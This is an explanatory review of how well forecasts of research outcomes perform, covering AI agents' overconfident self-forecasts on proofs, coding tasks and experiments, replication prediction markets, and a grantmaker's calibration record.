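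## AI research agents forecasting their own results

AI research agents are programs built on large language models that write code, run experiments or search for proofs with little human help. They can produce hundreds of scored forecasts within weeks, while a drug company may wait years to learn whether its forecasts were right. Researchers can ask an agent for its chance of success before it starts, use the same wording every time, and record every outcome. Surveys of human investigators seldom produce such complete data, because most investigators don't reply.

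### Forecasts on open conjectures

On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, compiled a list of 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies shapes with differential equations. A team of researchers had asked for problems that were still open and that the model had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability of success for each one and spent the next three weeks trying to prove or disprove them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*

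The team later excluded 13 problems. Eight had already been solved, two of them by the model while it was compiling the list. Three others did not state a clear true-or-false question. The last two omitted a condition in the original conjecture, and the model's answers relied on that omission.

On the remaining 87 problems the model's forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine (10.3%), all with proofs verified by the Lean proof checker. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than a constant forecast of 50%, but the AUC was 0.714.

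| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The forecasts were too high in every band. The share of problems solved still rose with the forecast, from about 5% in the two lowest bands to 37.5% in the fourth. The top band had only one problem, so its result is weak evidence.

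The model's forecasts rank the problems with an AUC of 0.714, but they improve only slightly on the base rate even after correction. Forecasting the 10.3% base rate for every problem would give a Brier score of 0.093. Replacing each forecast with the share of problems solved in its band would bring the model's score down to about 0.083, and even that small advantage relies on a correction fitted to the same problems.

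Khaitan and colleagues propose using the forecasts to choose which problems to attempt. The model solved four of the 17 problems (23.5%) to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, and five of the other 70 (7.1%). Someone with enough computing time for only 17 problems would have solved four by choosing those with the highest forecasts, compared with about two by choosing at random, but would have missed the other five that the model solved.

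Nine successes are too few to establish that the ranking works. If the forecasts were worthless, there would still be about a 7% chance of four or more of the nine solved problems ranking in the top 17. The nine successes were also not all independent, since one argument settled two problems about magnetic fields and another settled three about curved surfaces. When the team allowed for such links, using a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval for the AUC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

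The model may also have put more effort into the problems it rated highly. Khaitan and colleagues do not report the effort spent on each problem, and they accept that unequal effort could have contributed to the ranking. In that case, the forecasts would have helped cause the successes they predicted, as managers' forecasts can when managers use them to assign staff. A fair test would spend the same amount of effort on every problem.

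In many of the failures, the model found a way to reduce a conjecture to a simpler statement and gave a high forecast, as if the reduction were nearly a full proof. It gave one problem about a curved surface in hyperbolic space an 85% chance, then reduced it to two conditions that it could not prove. The same thing happened with the problem it gave a 90% chance.

The model's choice of problems also inflated the gap. It kept only conjectures it rated at 50% or more, and a list chosen by forecast will contain many that the forecaster overrated. The study therefore can't show how the model would have done on problems it thought unlikely, or on problems someone else picked.

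### Forecasts on programming tasks

Programming benchmarks avoid this kind of selection because the researchers choose the tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) used 1,140 short Python tasks. They asked each model for its chance of solving a task in one attempt and warned it that failing after a confident forecast would be a serious mistake. The model attempted the task separately. They also switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model could not work out the solution before forecasting.

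All the models were overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable models did not generally forecast better. Only Anthropic's Claude models became both less overconfident and better at ranking as their general ability rose.

A second experiment tested whether seeing past failures would correct the models' forecasts. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would on average earn nothing. Before each decision, the model could see its earlier submissions and their results. On the ninth contract, every model still forecast a success rate above 50%.

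Some models nonetheless made better decisions. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered, although its stated probabilities had fallen much less, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions and earned about nothing. The gains came mainly from accepting fewer contracts, as the models became little better at telling which tasks they could do. All the models' decisions roughly matched their forecasts, in that they chose much as someone would who believed the stated probabilities and disliked losing money.

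Longer tasks let a forecaster revise a forecast as the work proceeds. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks, each requiring changes across several files of a software project. A second copy of the same model forecast whether the first would succeed. This is slightly different from a self-forecast, and closer to asking a colleague with identical training. The copy gave one forecast before the work began, three during it and one after reading the finished code.

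| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after reading the code | AUC before the work | AUC after reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Reading the finished code did not make the forecasts better at separating successes from failures, and may have made them worse, although the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the forecaster from how hard the task was. In one example, the forecast rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it, but the code failed.

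Updating forecasts during the work didn't help either. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, by which point it was too pessimistic. It fell about as much for tasks that succeeded as for tasks that failed. A falling forecast is useful only if it falls further for projects in trouble, as it did at Monsanto.

Asking the reviewing copy of the model to look for bugs, rather than to judge whether the code was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this lowered the forecasts equally for successful and failed attempts, and ordinary statistical recalibration corrected their average level far better. For the other two models, the forecasts fell more for failed attempts. This suggests that looking for bugs helped those models tell failures from successes, though with 100 tasks the difference could be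 due to chance.

Barkan and colleagues found similar overconfidence on another 499 multi-step tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models with extended reasoning forecast no better than models without it. Stronger models have appeared since both studies and would solve more of these tasks, so the gaps between forecast and actual success would probably be different today.

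### Forecasts of an experiment's score

Research agents often need to predict a quantity, such as how much a change will improve a program, rather than a yes-or-no outcome. In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), agents wrote algorithms to find motifs, short recurring patterns in DNA where proteins attach. The agents ran on Z.ai's GLM-4.7 model and improved their algorithms over at least 15 rounds. In each round, an agent had to write down a range for its next score before writing any code.

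Smith ran several versions of this procedure, leaving out a different step in each, with ten agents per version. In the five versions that kept the prediction step, between 32% and 61% of scores fell inside the range the agent had predicted. In four of these versions, most of the misses were below the range, meaning the agents had expected better results than they got. In the fifth, the misses were split evenly above and below. The forecasts did not become more accurate during a run, even though the agents could read the results of their earlier rounds.

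The hit rates alone don't show how overconfident the agents were, because checking a range's calibration requires a stated probability. A 50% hit rate is correct for ranges meant to hold half the time but very poor for ranges meant to hold 90% of the time. The direction of the misses is clearer evidence of optimism.

The hit rate was lowest, at 32%, when agents did not have to explain afterwards why a prediction had been right or wrong. Having to explain may have helped them set more realistic ranges, or simply wider ones. It did not lead to better algorithms, since agents without this step scored higher on average than agents that followed the full procedure. Agents that made no predictions also scored higher than those that followed the full procedure (0.848 against 0.803), but this difference is smaller than the minimum of about 0.063 that Smith calculates ten runs per version can reliably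 detect.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* Three models proposed 288 changes to machine-learning programs and carried them out. Five models, including those three, then predicted each new score from the description and the code, without seeing the result. This allows a comparison between a model's forecasts for its own ideas and for other models' ideas.

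The models did not favour their own ideas. The advantage they gave their own work, relative to other models' predictions for the same idea, averaged 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). Results from Kaddour and colleagues were less clear. GPT rated its own code 23 percentage points higher than code from other models, but Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points above its own. Since forecasts were too high for every combination of models, a preference for one's own work can't be the main reason they were too high.

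The models correctly predicted the direction of a change for 69% of ideas at worst and 82% at best. Predictions by the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half the variance in the size of the changes (R² = 0.49), while those by the worst, Kimi K3, explained 13%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would on average achieve about 70% of the gain of the best idea. That would be useful to a laboratory that can test only a few of its ideas.

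They also conclude that the models underestimate large changes, because each extra unit of actual change went with only 0.61 units of predicted change for Opus 5.5. But anyone forecasting from incomplete information should predict less extreme values than those that occur, as in Kahneman and Tversky's correction formula. Calibration depends on how large the change turned out to be when the model predicted one of a given size. The slopes of the two comparisons multiply to R², which is 0.49 for Opus 5.5, so the second slope is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.80. By this measure the models overestimated the effects of their ideas, since changes were about a fifth smaller than Opus 5.5 predicted and, by the same calculation, about two fifths smaller than Kimi K3 predicted.

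### Models as outsiders

Models can also forecast the results of research they took no part in. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments that other models and human experts had designed, given the earlier results from the same project. Always predicting the last score would give an average scaled error of 0.608, and random variation in training keeps the error from falling below about 0.211. The latest models had closed about half of this gap, and if the trend continues, models will close 90% of it around October 2030.

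Choosing between two ideas is an easier form of the same problem and resembles a funder's choice between proposals. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tests this with 11,488 pairs of published methods taken from public rankings of language-processing systems. The forecaster reads descriptions of two methods without their results and predicts which scored higher on a given test. GPT-5 chose correctly 61.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A much smaller model that Mule and colleagues trained on past pairs reached 77.1%.

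The larger gain from training suggests that a record of past outcomes can matter more than general ability. But the two methods in each pair always differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations, so there were no close contests, and all the pairs came from ideas that had worked well enough for someone to report. A funder has to choose among proposals, many of which will fail, some without ever producing a result.

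Forecasts in the natural sciences are much less accurate. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, biology and chemistry experiments published after March 2025. Models had no web search, so they could not look up the answers. Fifteen models answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts in the relevant fields answered about 20% correctly. Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points, but background that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it.

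The experts were far better than the models at judging which of their own predictions to trust. Both groups rated, from one to five, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. However, the models were more accurate on questions the experts rated more feasible, so an expert's ratings could help someone decide when to rely on a model's forecast.

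Models' forecasts of other people's projects can also be too low. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked four models whether large, late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Their average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%, but 75% of the trials were completed. Three of the models had Brier scores between 0.101 and 0.130, compared with 0.193 for the base rate. The training data may have included some of the trials' outcomes, which would make the models look more skilful than they are.

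### Comparison with human investigators

The model that attempted the conjectures and the principal investigators who forecast their own trial results were both too optimistic, but both ranked their projects better than chance. The model's forecasts were off by 51 percentage points, compared with 16 for the investigators.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions and found that, like people, they were most overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on easy ones. This similarity doesn't show that models and people are overconfident for the same reason. The simplest explanation is statistical. If stated confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it will be too high on hard tasks, whatever produces it. Models also learn from text written by people and may copy how people express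 confidence, in which case the similarity would not be independent evidence. Models have no grants to win or careers to protect, so their optimism shows that overconfidence can arise without those motives, but not that researchers are free of them.

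## Forecasts of replication: surveys and prediction markets

When a team tries to replicate published studies, researchers outside the team often forecast which findings will hold up. Organisers have scored thousands of these forecasts. The results show how much informed researchers can tell from a published paper, and how optimistic they are about work that is not their own.

### How a replication market works

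Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled the forecasts from four projects in psychology, economics and social science that used similar methods. Each team fixed rules for choosing papers, such as a set of journals and years, and usually took one key finding from each paper. It asked the original authors to comment on its replication plan and decided in advance what would count as success.

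Three of the projects used the usual test of replication, a significant effect in the same direction as the original, with a p-value threshold of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.) The fourth, Many Labs 2, repeated each study in many laboratories and set the threshold at 0.0001.

Before the results became public, the organisers recruited forecasters, mostly academics, through blogs, mailing lists and Twitter. Each forecaster filled in a survey giving the probability that each finding would replicate, then received tokens to trade with. Each finding had a contract that paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing otherwise. Someone who gave a finding a 70% chance could buy its contract for 0.50 tokens and expect to gain 0.20. Buying pushed the price up and selling pushed it down. The markets stayed open for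 up to two weeks, and the organisers later converted the winnings into money.

In a market with a few dozen traders, a buyer might wait a long time for a seller. A computer program therefore traded with anyone at any time, using a formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule. A trader who moves the price from p to q eventually gains

b × ln(q / p) tokens if the finding replicates, and b × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) if it does not,

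where b is a constant that determines how many tokens it takes to move the price. Suppose b is 10, the price is 0.50 and a trader believes the true chance is 80%. Moving the price to 0.80 would gain 4.7 tokens if the finding replicated and lose 9.2 if it did not, an expected gain of 1.9. Stopping at 0.70 has an expected gain of 1.7, and going on to 0.90 has one of 1.5. Traders therefore do best by moving the price to the probability they believe, just as forecasters scored by the Brier score do best by stating it.

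Real traders have few tokens and may dislike risk, so they often stop trading before the price reaches their own estimate. The final price is a compromise that gives more weight to people who bet more. Gordon and colleagues treat this price as a probability, with some caveats.

The simplest way to score a market is to count a final price of 0.50 or more as a forecast of success and find the share of forecasts that were right. This share, usually called accuracy, is a poor measure of calibration. If a market priced every finding that later replicated at 0.99 and every other finding at 0.49, its accuracy would be perfect. But none of the findings priced at 0.49 would have replicated, whereas about half would have if the prices were well calibrated.

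### The evidence up to 2021

The four projects covered 103 findings, of which 50 replicated. The final market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 75 findings (73%) and the average survey answers for 68 (66%), a difference that could be due to chance. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the correlation with outcomes was 0.58 for prices and 0.56 for survey answers.

Low market prices predicted failure more reliably than high prices predicted success. Only three of the 31 findings priced below 0.50 replicated, while 47 of the 72 priced at 0.50 or above did (65%). The average price was 0.63 and the average survey answer was 61%, but only 49% of the findings replicated.

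The average price, the spread of prices and their correlation with the outcomes imply a Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.19 for the markets and 0.21 for the surveys. Forecasting either 50% or the overall replication rate for every finding would have scored 0.25. Lowering every price by 14 points to correct for average optimism would have improved the markets' score to about 0.17, though the 14 points were estimated from the same findings. The markets' main strength was telling apart findings that did and didn't replicate, but their optimism cancelled about a quarter of the benefit.

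On average, 65% of the total reduction in error came in the first hour of trading and 90% within the first week. Later trades mostly added noise. The traders had already thought about each finding when they answered the survey, which may explain the fast start.

A rule based only on the original p-value was as accurate as the markets. Among findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less, 34 of 46 (74%) replicated, compared with 16 of 57 (28%) among the rest. Predicting success only for the first group would therefore have been right for 75 of the 103 findings, the same number as the markets. The cut-off came from an earlier proposal, so it had not been tuned to these findings. The market prices were still more informative, because they also reflected degrees of doubt, and they correlated more strongly with the outcomes (0.58, against 0.46 for the cut-off).

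### Markets since 2021

In some later tests, forecasts were worse at distinguishing findings that replicated from those that did not. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, set up markets on well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making, half of which had been cited more than 1,000 times. Students at the University of Hong Kong ran the replications, and early-career researchers later joined many of these projects. The markets had 64 traders in 2019 and 50 in 2020, and each trader received $50 to trade with.

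Sixteen of the 28 findings (57%) replicated, while the average market price was 70% and the average survey answer was 65%. The market and the survey each predicted 18 outcomes correctly, and forecasting that every finding would replicate would have been correct for 16. Prices correlated with outcomes at 0.43 and survey answers at 0.26. The market's Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's was 0.24, and always forecasting the base rate would also have scored about 0.24. The survey was therefore hardly more useful than knowing how often such findings replicate.

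With so few findings, the market's correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.69. It was 0.08 in the first round and 0.56 in the second, a difference that may be due to chance. Eight of the forecasts were also unusually complicated because success depended on how many of several tests matched the original results. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that forecasts can complement replications but not replace them.

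Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, tested forecasts of whether claims in papers posted online before peer review would replicate. Members of small groups estimated the replicability of 100 claims, discussed their estimates and then revised them. The team also ran a prediction market and carried out 29 high-powered replications.

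Experienced groups correctly predicted 61% of the replication outcomes, while beginners and the market each got 69% right. A rule using the original p-values got 76% right. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so always predicting success would have been right 66% of the time. The market's average price was 62%, slightly below the actual replication rate.

The largest forecasting effort was part of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded to find faster ways of judging research. The programme repeated studies from 164 papers, of which 49% replicated by the usual test. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) describes two teams' forecasts of the replicability of 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction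 markets, while repliCATS used structured group discussion and combined the members' estimates mathematically.

The researchers checked both methods against 37 independent replications. Median accuracy was 73% for the markets and 68% for the groups. Mody and colleagues report a range of 68% to 76% for the markets and 59% to 78% for the groups, depending on the measure. The top figures overstate the accuracy of both methods, because picking the best of several measures after seeing the outcomes inflates the result. With only 37 replications, the standard error of these percentages is about seven points, so the results do not show which method is better.

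Surveys and prediction markets both had a median AUC of 0.76, the same as principal investigators achieved when forecasting whether their own trials would have positive results. The tasks are too different for this comparison to show whether insiders or outsiders forecast better. Neither the accuracy nor the AUC shows whether the forecasts were too high on average.

### Using a market to choose what to replicate

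A replication can cost far more than a forecast, so a market might help researchers decide which findings to test. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) tried this with 41 online experiments published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. The team told 162 social scientists in advance that it would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices and the 12 with the lowest.

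Contracts on untested studies could not pay out, so traders would have ignored any study that looked likely to end up in the middle. The team therefore promised to replicate two randomly chosen studies from the remaining 17 and to multiply the payoffs by the inverse of each study's chance of selection. A middling study had a chance of 2/17, so its contracts paid 8.5 times as much if the team tested it. This made trading on it as worthwhile, on average, as trading on any other study.

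Ten of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated (83%), compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced (33%). Neither of the two randomly chosen studies replicated. Prices correlated with outcomes at 0.51, and the market's Brier score was 0.188, better than 0.202 for the survey and 0.249 for always forecasting the base rate. The market was also well calibrated on average, with a mean price of 58.5% for the 26 studies, of which 54% replicated.

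The design makes these forecasts look better at separating findings that replicate from those that don't than they would be on a typical set of studies. The team mostly tested the findings with the most extreme market prices and left out 15 with middling prices, whose outcomes are the hardest to predict. Traders' knowledge of the topics did not seem to matter much. They rated their expertise at 2.3 out of 7 on average, and their forecasts were not significantly more accurate for studies on which they rated it higher.

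### Where prices were too high

The markets differ much more in calibration than their overall accuracy suggests. The table compares each market with a forecaster who always predicts whichever outcome turned out to be more common.

| Findings tested | Number | Replicated | Average price | Market right | Always predicting the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals, 2008 | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 63% |
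| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 54% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 62% |
| COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 66% | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Online experiments (decision market) | 26 | 54% | 59% | not reported | 54% |
| Classic psychology experiments | 28 | 57% | 70% | 64% | 57% |

Average prices were 13 to 19 points too high in four of the markets and within five points of the replication rate in the other three. The Many Labs 2 market had the largest gap but was right 21 points more often than the constant forecast. The market on COVID-19 preprints had almost the right average price but distinguished little between claims that replicated and claims that did not. The economics market did badly on both measures. Each gap is uncertain because the markets covered so few findings. Chandrashekar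 and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more in their market. But the pooled gap in the first four markets is much too large to be due to chance.

Prices are probably high partly because published effects are often inflated. In SCORE, the median effect size, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The projects on psychology journals and experimental economics chose sample sizes that gave about 90% power to detect an effect as large as the original. If the true effect is half that size, the same sample has about a 37% chance of producing a significant result. A trader who correctly believes that an effect exists could therefore still lose money by betting that it will replicate.

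To avoid missing real effects, the project on *Nature* and *Science* papers collected more data whenever a replication failed at first, until it had 90% power to detect half the original effect. The average market price almost exactly matched the share of findings that replicated. Many Labs 2 had even more power, but its market prices were on average 19 percentage points too high. Its strict significance threshold of 0.0001 may explain some of the gap, but traders probably also overestimated how many of the effects were real.

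Researchers also overestimated how much replication rates differ between fields. According to Social Science Space's *Using prediction markets to forecast replication across fields* (2020), forecasters expected economics to do best and psychology and education to do worst. People interested in economics gave that field higher forecasts than others did, but interest in other fields had no such effect. Forecasters who had taken part in a replication expected a lower rate overall.

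SCORE's results did not support the expected order. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reported replication rates between 42.5% and 49% in every field with more than 20 replicated papers, including economics and psychology. Education had only 13 papers, too few to say much about that field.

### Forecasts in cancer biology

Forecasts were least accurate in laboratory research on cancer. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 experts and 58 trainees to forecast the results of the first six mouse studies repeated by the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a replication would again find a statistically significant effect, and a 50% chance that the effect would be as large as the original.

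Five of the six replications had reported results when the team scored the forecasts, and none had succeeded by either standard. The average Brier score for the forecasts of significance was 0.55, more than twice as bad as forecasting 50% every time. If each replication had an independent 75% chance of success, all five would fail only about once in 1,000 times.

The five initial failures were partly bad luck. The New York Times (2026) reports that the project eventually repeated 50 experiments and that fewer than half of the results held up. If half had held up, the first five would all have failed only about 3% of the time. But the 75% forecast was at least 25 points too high for the project as a whole. The study also can't show whether the experts could tell good findings from bad, because none of the five replications succeeded.

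Researchers who worked closer to the topic were more optimistic. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman found many of their experts among people who had published on the same subject as one of the original studies. When the experts forecast the study that had led to their selection, 63% of their forecasts were 75% or higher, compared with 51% for the other studies. Their Brier scores were also worse on their own subject (0.61 against 0.52), although that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

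When every replication fails, the more optimistic forecaster always scores worse, so the specialists' poorer scores do not mean that they know less. They might have scored better on a set that included some successes. The difference in optimism is more informative, because original authors are closer to their findings than any of these experts and may be more optimistic still.

The researchers may have overrated the original findings or underestimated how hard it is to repeat someone else's mouse experiment. Some laboratories had to remake materials that were no longer available, and critics argued that the project's fixed protocols prevented it from adjusting when problems arose.

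### Automated prediction

SCORE's founder, Adam Russell, hoped computers could learn to give each study something like a credit score. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, describe the three systems the programme built, including a market in which bots traded. The systems matched the general spread of human judgements modestly well but failed to distinguish findings that replicated from those that did not.

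The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that coordinated SCORE's replications, then ran an open competition called the Predicting Replicability Challenge. In each of three rounds, teams trained their models on past replications and scored each new claim from 0 to 1 on its chance of replicating.

| Round | Claims | Share that replicated | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
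|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | about 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

No team in the first round did better than a forecaster who always said 50%. The second round was much better. In the top-rated fifth of claims, 78% replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom fifth, and the scores were fairly close to the actual replication rates. The teams had the first-round outcomes to train on, which probably helped. The abstract of *Predicting Replicability Challenge* gives a median AUC of 0.53 for the first round and 0.66 for the second, still below the 0.76 for SCORE's human forecasters on a different set of claims.

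The third round used findings on health behaviour from a different project. The models still separated strong claims from weak ones, but claims with the highest scores replicated much less often than the scores implied. The Center for Open Science suggests that the models' scores reflected the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds. A correction learned from past projects can therefore fail when the base rate changes. The third round covered only 41 claims, so some of the decline may be due to chance.

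The competition figures also somewhat overstate the teams' accuracy, because they use each team's best model, chosen by its score on the outcomes. Before the final round, the organisers set a target of consistently scoring below 0.20, and they did not consider a score just under 0.25 good enough for assessing research.

### New studies are harder to forecast than published findings

All of these forecasts concern already published positive results. A forecaster could read the paper and check its p-value and sample size. Someone forecasting their own project before it starts has none of this evidence.

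One prediction market covered new research. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, researchers bet on 22 hypotheses about how groups innovate in an online game. A hypothesis succeeded if the data favoured it at least ten to one over the alternative. Marcoci and colleagues report that the market and the survey were each right about only half of the hypotheses. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the accuracy of replication markets depends heavily on forecasters having the original result to read. The cancer specialists who forecast ongoing trials also had no result to read, and one of the two groups could not tell which trials would succeed.

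### What authors believe about their own findings

Hardly any evidence exists on how well authors predict whether their own published findings will replicate. The obvious test is to ask authors for a probability before someone else repeats their study, and then score the answers. No published study seems to have done this on a useful scale, although replication teams often already ask the original authors to comment on the design.

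Authors know things about their studies that traders in a prediction market cannot see. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) collected 13 statements from psychologists who had lost confidence in one of their own published findings because of their own mistakes. In one, Christopher Chabris explains that his 1992 study of chess masters reported the most favourable of many analyses, which used an unusual rule for discarding extreme data points. Readers of the paper would not have known about the other analyses.

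The statements do not show that authors can forecast replication. The psychologists volunteered, most of them wrote years after publishing, and none gave a probability that anyone could check. Rohrer and colleagues also excluded authors whose doubts came from other people's failed replications. In a separate survey, they found that losing confidence in one's own work is common but that researchers rarely say so in public. Outsiders cannot take unpublished doubts into account in their forecasts.

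In *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research*, 874 researchers said they had tried to replicate one of their own published studies, and 373 (43%) had failed at least once. Of the 880 who had tried to replicate another team's study, 724 (82%) had failed at least once. Researchers may find their own results easier to repeat because they have the same equipment and know the unwritten details. They may also have tried other people's studies more often, which would give them more chances to fail. The survey did not record what they had expected, so these rates do not show whether they were overconfident.

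Other surveys ask about research in general. *How Do We Choose Our Giants?* asked authors of psychology articles how 76 features of a study, such as its sample size, would affect their confidence that a finding would replicate. *The hidden side of animal cognition research* asked scientists how well studies in their own area would replicate, and whether they could tell which ones would. These questions did not ask respondents how likely a particular finding of their own was to replicate, which is the forecast that a replication could test.

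## What funders' own records show

Funders follow many projects from proposal to result, so they are well placed to test forecasts about research. Nearly all the forecasts they have scored come from their own staff and reviewers, who choose projects but do not carry them out. Like applicants, and unlike traders in replication markets, these outsiders judge work that has not started.

### Staff forecasts at Open Philanthropy

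The fullest record comes from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). A staff member who recommends a grant writes an internal paper making the case for it, with an optional section for predictions. Each prediction needs a probability, an event and a date (Prieto, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, 2022). One staff member gave a 70% chance that by the start of 2018 a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK. Another gave a 20% chance that by July 2022 somebody would have tested a COVID-19 vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers.

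Once the funder approves a grant, the predictions about it go into a database. The staff member who made them later marks each one true, false or not assessed, often while preparing to renew the grant. A personal chart then compares that person's stated probabilities with the outcomes.

By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, typically three to eight per grant, and 1,345 had come due. Staff had marked 743 as true or false, and 382 of these (51%) were true.

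| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| Over 10%, up to 20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| Over 20%, up to 30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| Over 30%, up to 40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Over 40%, up to 50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| Over 50%, up to 60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| Over 60%, up to 70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| Over 70%, up to 80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
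| Over 80%, up to 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

In most bands, the share of predictions that came true was close to the stated probability. Prieto concludes that staff were reasonably well calibrated except above 90%, where only five of eight predictions came true. If each of the eight had really had a 95% chance, five or fewer would have come true less than once in 100 times. But with ten bands, at least one odd result is more likely to occur by chance, so overconfidence is likely but not certain. Predictions of exactly 90% fall in the band below, where 83% came true. Prieto advises staff who feel almost certain to give a lower number, and the table supports that advice mainly for predictions above 90%.

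A prediction can't exceed the top of its band, so the average prediction was at most about 55%. Staff therefore overestimated by at most about three points overall, compared with 16 to 59 points for principal investigators forecasting their own trials. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the staff, because their form also invited predictions about things that worried them. Overestimating the probability of a setback is pessimistic, and it can offset an overly hopeful prediction elsewhere in the average.

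Open Philanthropy's staff had a Brier score of 0.217, modestly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Prieto puts their discrimination at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Outcome uncertainty was almost exactly 0.25, so their miscalibration must have been about 0.004, far lower than the principal investigators' on any outcome. Recalibrating their forecasts would therefore barely improve their score. They could improve it much more by getting better at separating likely events from unlikely ones.

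The counts in the table imply an AUC of about 0.71, similar to the 0.70 to 0.73 that cancer specialists achieved when forecasting other people's trials. But the staff chose which events to forecast, and these ranged from hiring an analyst to testing a vaccine on infected volunteers. Knowing that most organisations manage to hire people improves the AUC but doesn't help anyone decide which of two similar grants will do better.

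Prieto reports that staff make most of these predictions in seconds or minutes. A colleague, Luke Muehlhauser, suspects that people can become calibrated just by reflecting on how little they know, but that discrimination requires research into each question. Prieto is unsure whether that research would be worth the time. For comparison, untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21. They answered different questions and could update their forecasts, while Open Philanthropy's staff forecast only once.

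### Long horizons and chosen questions

Forty-nine percent of the predictions were for outcomes two years away or less, and 13% were for outcomes four years away or more. The longer-range predictions were about as accurate as the shorter-range ones, which is surprising because accuracy in the Good Judgment Project fell as the time to the outcome grew.

Prieto's explanation is that staff choose what to predict, and may skip questions about the distant future that look hopeless. On PredictionBook, a website where people forecast on questions they pick themselves, long-range forecasts tend to score better than short-range ones. In the Good Judgment Project, the organisers chose the questions, so participants had less chance to avoid hard ones.

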